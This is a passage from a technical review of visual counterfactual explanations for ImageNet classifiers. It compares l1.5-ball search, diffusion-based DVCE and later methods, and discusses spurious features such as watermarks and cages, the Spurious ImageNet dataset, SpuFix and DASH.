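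They also show randomly selected images, each with a random target from a group of related classes. In one, where the target was a crutch, the search painted a ghostly crutch on top of a flagpole because there was no sensible place for one between the lighthouse and the sea. A compass gained the numerals of a digital watch but remained a compass. The soccer ball that never became a tennis ball comes from the same set.

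Boreiko and colleagues give three reasons why a counterfactual may not be meaningful: the budget is too small, the model hasn't learned the right features, or the model relies on spurious ones. They write that these limitations only reflect imperfect classifiers and "are not a failure of VCEs". That is fair for the last two reasons but not for the budget. Even a budget of 100 was too small to turn the soccer ball yellow, and a perfect classifier wouldn't help, because it would still classify the result as a soccer ball.

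The flagpole is harder to diagnose. All five restarts of the search may have missed a better picture, or the classifier may really treat a faint crutch-like overlay as a crutch, which would be worth knowing. A user can't tell which from the picture alone, and that is a weakness of the method as an explanation. Low confidence gives some warning, but Boreiko and colleagues calibrated the confidence on ordinary test images, so it may be less reliable for such an image.

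### The case against a second model

Boreiko and colleagues work in image space to show the classifier's behaviour "without the influence of an auxiliary model". They succeed in the literal sense, since the search uses only the classifier's gradients. But for someone who uses an ordinary network, the robust classifier is itself a kind of auxiliary model.

The main alternative was guided diffusion. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can produce a realistic picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. A classifier can guide the process by pushing each step towards a target class. Boreiko and colleagues adapted Blended Diffusion, a method for editing images from text descriptions, so that each step tried to increase

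$$\lambda_g \log \hat p(k\mid z) - \lambda_{1.5}\sum_i |z_i-x_{0,i}|^{1.5} - \lambda_P\,P(z,x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $z$ is the current estimate of the noise-free result. $P$ is LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing their features in a pretrained network.

The weights were hard to choose because the best values differed between images. For the multiple-norm robust model, $\lambda_g=100$ and $\lambda_{1.5}=0.2$ worked best for turning a cougar into a cheetah. The same weights gave no meaningful result for turning a fig into a pineapple, where $\lambda_{1.5}=0.025$ worked best. None of the settings tested worked well for turning a coral reef into a valley. Some results replaced the whole picture, and others were blurred or had black and red dots.

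The objection to that adaptation is reasonable, but it rests on three examples and doesn't rule out diffusion methods in general. Four of the five authors found a way around the problem within five months.

### Diffusion with fixed settings

The new method, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), came out in October 2022. Augustin and colleagues add noise to the original photograph but stop halfway through the usual noising process, so that the layout survives and the details can change. They then remove the noise again, guiding each step with

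$$g = C_c\,\frac{a}{\|a\|_2} - C_d\,\frac{b}{\|b\|_2}$$

where $a$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the target class and $b$ is the gradient of the l1 distance from the original. Dividing each gradient by its own length means that a classifier with large gradients pushes no harder than one with small gradients. DVCE also scales the guidance to the size of the diffusion model's own prediction. As a result, Augustin and colleagues could use $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$ for every image and classifier.

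This is enough for a robust classifier. With an ordinary one, the guidance still produces something close to an adversarial example, and the picture hardly changes. DVCE therefore uses the multiple-norm robust model as a helper. If the helper's gradient is within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient, DVCE follows the helper. Otherwise it projects the helper's gradient onto a cone of 30 degrees around the explained classifier's gradient, which gives the direction

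$$u = \cos(30^\circ)\,\hat v + \sin(30^\circ)\,\hat w_\perp$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction of the explained classifier's gradient, and $\hat w_\perp$ is the direction of the component of the helper's gradient perpendicular to $\hat v$. A small step along $u$ always raises the explained classifier's target probability, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

The formula gives the explained classifier more weight than the helper (0.87 against 0.5), but the recognisable features could still come largely from the helper. The explained classifier's gradient looks mostly like noise to people, and diffusion models are good at removing noise. When Augustin and colleagues varied the angle, 15 degrees or less often produced no features of the target class, while 30 degrees or more produced them in every image they tried. They chose 30 degrees to stay close to the classifier they were explaining.

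### DVCE against the l1.5 method

For the comparison, Augustin and colleagues used both methods to explain the multiple-norm robust model, so DVCE didn't need the cone projection. They also improved the FID test by splitting the ImageNet classes into two sets, turning images from each set into related classes in the other, and comparing the results with real images from the target set. Unchanged photographs score 41.5 on this test, so a method can no longer do well by changing nothing.

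In a new user study, 20 researchers in machine learning and related areas rated 44 counterfactuals on the same three questions as before.

| | DVCE | l1.5 method, radius 150 | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean target confidence | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| Mean l1.5 distance from the original | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| Meaningful (%) | 62.0 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Realistic (%) | 34.7 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
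| Subtle (%) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

DVCE clearly beats the l1.5 method on FID and on meaningful features, but the choice of radius complicates the comparison. In both the FID test and the user study, Augustin and colleagues ran the l1.5 method at radius 150, three times the usual radius, because it gives the highest confidence and still changes the image less than DVCE does. For the example pictures in the same paper, they instead gave each image the smallest radius out of 50, 75, 100 and 150 that reached a confidence of 0.90. Larger radii bring more visible artefacts, so some of the ten-point gap in realism may come from the use of radius 150. A smaller radius would have lowered confidence and probably produced fewer meaningful features.

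A method can also get high realism ratings from human judges by barely changing the image, which explains Blended Diffusion's high rating. For example, it left a photograph of a siamang almost unchanged when the target class was gorilla. Of the participants, 80% called the result realistic and 20% called it meaningful.

DVCE's great advantage is that it can explain ordinary, accurate classifiers. Augustin and colleagues applied it to a Swin Transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, none of which is robust. The drawback is that the images also depend on two other networks: the diffusion model, which determines what looks plausible, and the robust helper. Results varied about as much across three different helpers as they do across random seeds. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three helpers had been through multiple-norm fine-tuning and may have learned similar features.

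### Removing the helper

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They ran DVCE with and without the cone projection and had other classifiers label the resulting images. If only the classifier being explained chooses the target class, the image is probably closer to an adversarial example than to a counterfactual.

With the cone projection, ConvNeXt assigned 95% of the counterfactuals generated for it to the target class, and a Swin Transformer assigned 54% of them to that class. Without the projection, these figures fell to 83% and 20%. For counterfactuals generated for the Swin Transformer, removing the projection lowered its own figure from 90% to 71% and ConvNeXt's from 64% to 28%. So the diffusion model doesn't prevent adversarial changes by itself, and much of the agreement between networks depends on the robust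 classifier used in the projection.

Väth and colleagues also generated explanations for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class. As expected, this network assigned none of the pictures to the target class. The other classifiers assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class, but at most 4% when the cone projection was removed. The helper had put the target class into the pictures without any contribution from the network being explained.

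As a fix, Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any picture that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This catches the random network, but a picture can still pass if faint noise changes an ordinary classifier's decision while the helper supplies the features that people can see. Such a picture misleads the viewer about what the classifier responds to.

### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

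Researchers still disagree about how much a generative model should contribute. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a counterfactual correctly reveals the classifier's features matters more than how good it looks. Boreiko and colleagues had a similar priority. But Bender and colleagues' own method still uses a diffusion model, and it guides the search with gradients from a smoother copy of the classifier that they train to imitate the original.

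Bender and colleagues have evidence that the diffusion model helps. Using artificial images of a square against a plain background, they checked whether each successful counterfactual also changed the decision of a second copy of the classifier, trained from different starting weights. It did in 96.1% of cases with the diffusion model and 41.4% without it. They then used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier's reliance on the background, with a simulated user in place of a person. This removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors with the diffusion model and 32.8% without it. That is a better test of an explanation than judging whether it looks realistic, though the images are very simple. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the search still depends on auxiliary models.

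In *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues object that methods with extra encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own feature space and decision boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the classifier's internal features for an image across the boundary to the target class. But they have to train an image generator to turn the new features back into a picture. They tested Mirror-CFE on digits, clothing, blood cells and faces, which are much easier than the thousand classes of ImageNet.

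Zeng, Guo and colleagues (*FiRe*, August 2026) cited the l1.5 method as one that produces localized counterfactuals without a generative model's denoising steps. Their method keeps changes local with masks based on the classifier's gradients, but it needs a new generative model for each dataset, and training one took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four GPUs. They compared it with other generative methods on faces and chest X-rays, but not with the l1.5 method, so their results don't show which of the two explains a classifier better.

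*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, October 2026) returns to working directly with pixels, but it uses a flow model, a network that learns to transform images of one class into images of another. During training, the classifier sorts the training images and helps penalise results that miss the target class. After training, the flow model produces the counterfactual without following the classifier's gradients. So a method can work in image space and still rely on a second network to generate most of the image, which Boreiko and colleagues worked in image space to avoid.

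## Spurious features found in ImageNet classifiers

If a counterfactual search for "white shark" adds metal bars to a picture, the classifier probably uses bars as evidence for white sharks. Such a feature is spurious because it isn't part of the class, but the classifier uses it and it often appears with the class in the training images. Boreiko and colleagues describe three spurious features of the multiple-norm robust model, and their claim that counterfactuals are a "debugging tool" depends on these examples.

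### Watermarks, cages and anglers

While making counterfactuals for the "granny smith" apple class, Boreiko and colleagues kept seeing text-like shapes. Almost none of the training images for the class contain text, so they guessed that watermarks were responsible and checked the images by hand. Of 1,300 images, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those had the same one, from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarks, but apparently none has so many of one type.

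Counterfactuals for "white shark" often contained grids, while those for "tiger shark" and "hammerhead" didn't. Starting from a photograph of a coral reef, the search for "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, and the search for "white shark" produced only a grid. Many training images of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The reef comparison is a good control because only the target class changed. It also shows an advantage over heatmaps, which mark the parts of an existing picture that influenced a decision and so can't mark a grid that isn't in the photograph.

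Some of the counterfactuals for the tench contained human fingers or faces. Researchers already knew that many tench pictures show anglers holding the fish, so this example mainly confirms that the method can recover a known bias.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a related bias with a different method, which shows what makes a network treat two pictures as similar. On pictures from ImageNet's fish classes, all three networks they tested, which were trained without ImageNet's labels, responded to the people and not to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this more to how the networks learn than to the data. For example, two of the networks learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough to match them.

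Boreiko and colleagues don't report how many classes they looked at, or how often a strange counterfactual turned out not to reveal a spurious feature. Three examples show that the method can find such features, but not how efficiently.

### Testing the watermark

If the classifier treats the watermark as evidence for apples, adding it to other pictures should cause the classifier to mislabel them as granny smiths. Boreiko and colleagues simulated the iStockphoto watermark on the test images. In one case, it changed the robust model's prediction from "bell pepper" (confidence 0.95) to "granny smith" (0.65). They also measured the effect on the whole test set for the robust model, an ordinary ResNet50 and a much more accurate network, the Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7.

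The paper reports only percentages, but the counts can be reconstructed. ImageNet's public test set has 50 images per class. Calibrating the classifiers' confidence used 20,000 of the 50,000 images, which leaves 30 per class if the split was even. The reported recall figures (the share of real granny smiths that the classifier finds) are all multiples of one thirtieth, which is consistent with 30 images per class. The number of false positives can then be calculated from the precision, the share of "granny smith" answers that are correct. For the robust model without the watermark, 22 correct answers and a precision of 61.1% mean 14 wrong ones.

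The last column shows how many false positives each class would gain if the extra errors were spread evenly over the thousand classes. All counts in the table are reconstructions.

| Classifier | Accuracy, without → with watermark (%) | Granny smiths found, of 30 | False granny smiths | Gain expected from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-norm robust model | 57.5 → 50.4 | 22 → 21 | 14 → 27 | 2 |
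| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 28 → 25 | 3 → 22 | 4 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 → 84.1 | 28 → 28 | 3 → 13 | 1 |

The actual gains of 13, 19 and 10 are far larger than an even spread would give, though there is no reason to expect one. Boreiko and colleagues note that the lines in this watermark resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels, so those classes probably attract many of the errors. The paper doesn't give the rank of "granny smith" among all thousand classes, which would help.

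The ordinary ResNet50's precision drops from 90.3% to 53.2%, but it misclassified only 22 of nearly 30,000 other pictures as granny smiths, fewer than one in a thousand. The watermark probably changes the prediction for pictures that the network already rates as somewhat apple-like, and rarely causes a granny smith prediction by itself.

Boreiko and colleagues write that the number of false negatives stays the same. That is true for the Noisy Student network and nearly true for the robust model, but the ordinary ResNet50 missed five real granny smiths instead of two. For this network, the watermark's general damage outweighed any help it gave on apple pictures.

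A bigger gap in the test is that they tried no other overlay. Testing another agency's logo, or the same letters in a different order, would have shown whether the networks respond to this particular watermark or to any pale lettering. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) provide part of this comparison in *Mark My Words*. They stamped random seven-character strings on 998 ImageNet pictures and measured, across 20 networks, how well each class score separated the stamped pictures from the clean ones. The five classes most sensitive to Latin letters were ones associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". This is only weak evidence that "granny smith" responds to one specific watermark, because Bykov and colleagues didn't test that watermark and a class outside the top five could still be sensitive to lettering.

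Bykov and colleagues' results for Chinese characters leave little doubt that ImageNet networks learn watermarks in general. Researchers had already found that VGG16 used Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons, as *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) recounts. Bykov and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have little to do with writing. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the thousand classes were sensitive.

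Boreiko and colleagues did not test the cages and the anglers as they did the watermark. They also did not retrain a network without the 53 iStockphoto pictures, which would have been the most direct check of the cause.

### Does the private dataset have the same flaw?

The Noisy Student network was trained partly on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. Because the watermark affects this network too, Boreiko and colleagues suggest that JFT-300M contains the same artefact.

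The training procedure makes this a weak inference. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, first trained a teacher network on ImageNet's labelled images. Another ImageNet-trained network then selected images from JFT, and the teacher labelled them without using JFT's own labels. The student learned from both collections, so it was trained directly on the watermarked apples in ImageNet. If the teacher associated the watermark with apples, its labels could also have passed that mistake on to the student. The effect could therefore appear even if no apple in JFT-300M has a watermark.

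### The l1.5 ball is not essential

Boreiko and colleagues present these discoveries as a use of l1.5 counterfactuals. But they repeat the searches with the l1 and l2 balls in the appendix, and the l2 counterfactuals also reveal the text, the cages and the human features. The l1 counterfactuals have too many artefacts to be useful. The l1.5 ball may make a spurious feature easier to notice, but the paper doesn't include a measurement of that. The robust classifier matters much more, since the search would return noise without it.

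Three of the five authors joined Yannic Neuhaus to search all of ImageNet for spurious features. They used the same robust classifier but went back to an l2 ball. Their paper, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), was presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2023.

### Screening all thousand classes

A counterfactual starts from one photograph, and the one a developer chooses may not reveal the problem. Neuhaus and colleagues instead look within a class for groups of training images that raise the class score for different reasons. In the "hummingbird" class, about 15% of the training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

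The network's last hidden layer describes an image $x$ with 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x)$. The score of class $k$ before conversion to a probability, called its logit, is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of the weighted numbers, so that adding up its entries gives the logit apart from the constant. Neuhaus and colleagues run a principal component analysis on these lists for all training images of the class. This finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Each direction contributes

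$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x)-m_k\big)$$

to the logit, where $m_k$ is the class average of $\psi_k$ and $v_{l,j}$ is the $j$-th entry of $v_l$. The second factor measures how far the image lies from the average along the direction, and the first converts that distance into a change in the logit. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the image's logit and the class average.

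The screening then has four steps:

1. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, start from a plain grey image and change it within an l2 ball of radius 30 to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible.
2. Keep the ten resulting pictures to which the classifier gives the highest probability for the class.
3. Show a person each picture, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$, and heatmaps of where the contribution comes from.
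4. Mark the direction as spurious if the picture mainly shows something other than the class object, the five training images all contain that thing, and the heatmaps are mostly off the class object.

This test is demanding because it starts from a grey image. If the resulting image contains a bird feeder but no hummingbird, and the classifier still assigns a high probability to "hummingbird", that is strong evidence that the feeder alone is enough to produce the prediction. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature *harmful*.

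A machine-learning researcher needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and marked 337 directions. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. This is substantial progress towards the pipeline with "minimal human supervision" that Boreiko and colleagues left for future work, though it uses no counterfactuals.

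### Checking with real photographs

A generated picture of a bird feeder is evidence only about the robust model. To test other classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. For each of 100 spurious features, it has 75 real photographs that contain the feature but not the class object. They ranked the nine million pictures in the OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and kept those that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class. Two people also had to agree that the object was absent.

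The examples are more alarming than the watermark. Classifiers classify graffiti as a freight car and bees on a bird feeder as a hummingbird, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Tench is also among the 100 classes, so the dataset has 75 photographs without a tench that at least two classifiers misclassified as tench.

The score for each feature is an AUC, the probability that the classifier assigns a higher class probability to a random test image of the class than to a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the 100 features for a selection of classifiers, before and after a correction called SpuFix.

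| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-norm robust ResNet50 | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Another robust ResNet50 | 57.9 | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ResNet101 | 82.8 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.9 | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 86.8 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

Ordinary classifiers share many of the spurious features found in the robust one. This partly answers the objection that the method explains a substitute rather than the network people actually use. When a spurious feature comes from the training images, a substitute trained on the same images can reveal it. But the agreement isn't complete. The way the dataset was built also exaggerates the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers, because the robust model ranked the photographs and was one of the four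 models that selected them.

A developer also can't assume that the next pair of networks will rely on the same spurious features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two accurate classifiers for a task involving glasses that relied on quite different spurious patterns. A feature found in a robust substitute is a good hypothesis about an ordinary network, but it still has to be tested on that network.

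More training data helps, but doesn't solve the problem. The Noisy Student network, which also used JFT-300M in training, scores well above the ordinary EfficientNet-B7, so the extra data reduced reliance on these features overall, even if JFT-300M has flaws of its own. A network with a high AUC can still make many errors. A large ConvNeXt network gets an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, yet it labels more than 70% of the photographs without a quill as "quill".

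### Removing a feature without retraining

SpuFix uses the fact that the contributions add up to the logit. For each class, it subtracts the contributions of the spurious directions $S_k$ whenever they are positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

This needs no new labels or training. On the robust model, it raises the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of that loss desirable. For instance, many cropped test images for "puck" show no puck, so a model can classify them correctly only by using the players and the rink.

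The test favours SpuFix because SpuFix removes the same quantity that was used to rank the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten more pictures for each of three classes without using any model. The robust classifier wrongly predicted the class for 21 of these 30 pictures without SpuFix and for 7 with it. The sample is small, but the improvement is too large to be explained by selection alone.

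To correct another network, they look for the direction in its last hidden layer that varies most closely with $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ over the training images of the class. This works well for the second robust ResNet50, which gains 0.113, but most ordinary networks gain about 0.01 or less. Ordinary networks have less room to improve, but they also close a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score. The method therefore carries over to ordinary networks much better for identifying spurious features than for correcting them.

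SpuFix also covers only the features that someone has found and leaves all others in place. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses this problem for methods that train a network on edited images, where suppressing one shortcut can make the network rely more on another. SpuFix can't cause new learning of that kind because it doesn't retrain the network.

### How automatic can the search be?

Later methods are meant to reduce the human work further. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) counts which image parts change the decision across many images, instead of relying on the impression that something keeps appearing. In a controlled test with horses and zebras, a watermark planted in only 10% of the horse training images stood out in the counts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025)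 still uses a teacher to compare each image with its counterfactual and judge whether the real evidence for the class has changed. *UNBOX* (2026) needs no access to the training data or the network's internals. It generates images and descriptive words that get high confidence, and for "baseball player" it mostly found the surroundings of outdoor sports.

The most ambitious search comes from the Tübingen group itself. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for objects that vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, report seeing when they aren't there. They tested 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet. For each, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model under test. One version of DASH uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other turns them into pictures with a diffusion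 model and adjusts the diffusion model's input to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{"Yes"}) - \log(1-p_{\text{det}})$$

The first term rewards images in which the vision-language model classifies the object as present. The second penalises images in which a separate object detector finds it. DASH then retrieves similar real photographs from a collection of billions of web images and keeps those in which the model classifies the object as present but the detector does not find it. It also checks whether the model makes the same error on their nearest neighbours.

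The diffusion model causes less trouble here than in a visual counterfactual. Its pictures serve only as search queries and the evidence is real photographs, so it doesn't matter whether a detail came from the generator. Augustin and colleagues found more than 950,000 such photographs, in over 19,000 clusters, for three models. One of the models, PaliGemma, detected leopards in pictures of beads. When people checked 3,800 of the photographs found for PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object it had detected and 7.8% were ambiguous. On average, the photographs also caused errors in one other model 60% of the time, but in Llama 3.2-VL only 11% of the time.

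Fully automating the search for spurious features doesn't always work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried to group images automatically by their explanations, but the groups were almost never usable, so the researchers had to sort the images by hand.

Spurious features are also easier to find than to remove. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on the DASH photographs raised its accuracy on a separate benchmark of such errors from 56.4% to only 68.0%. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with photographs of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign ones. The method discovered the patches without prior information about them, and its filter identified images containing them with 95.5% precision. Adding a patch to malignant images that the classifier had got right caused errors on 74.9% of them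 before filtering, and on 59.9% after filtering and retraining.
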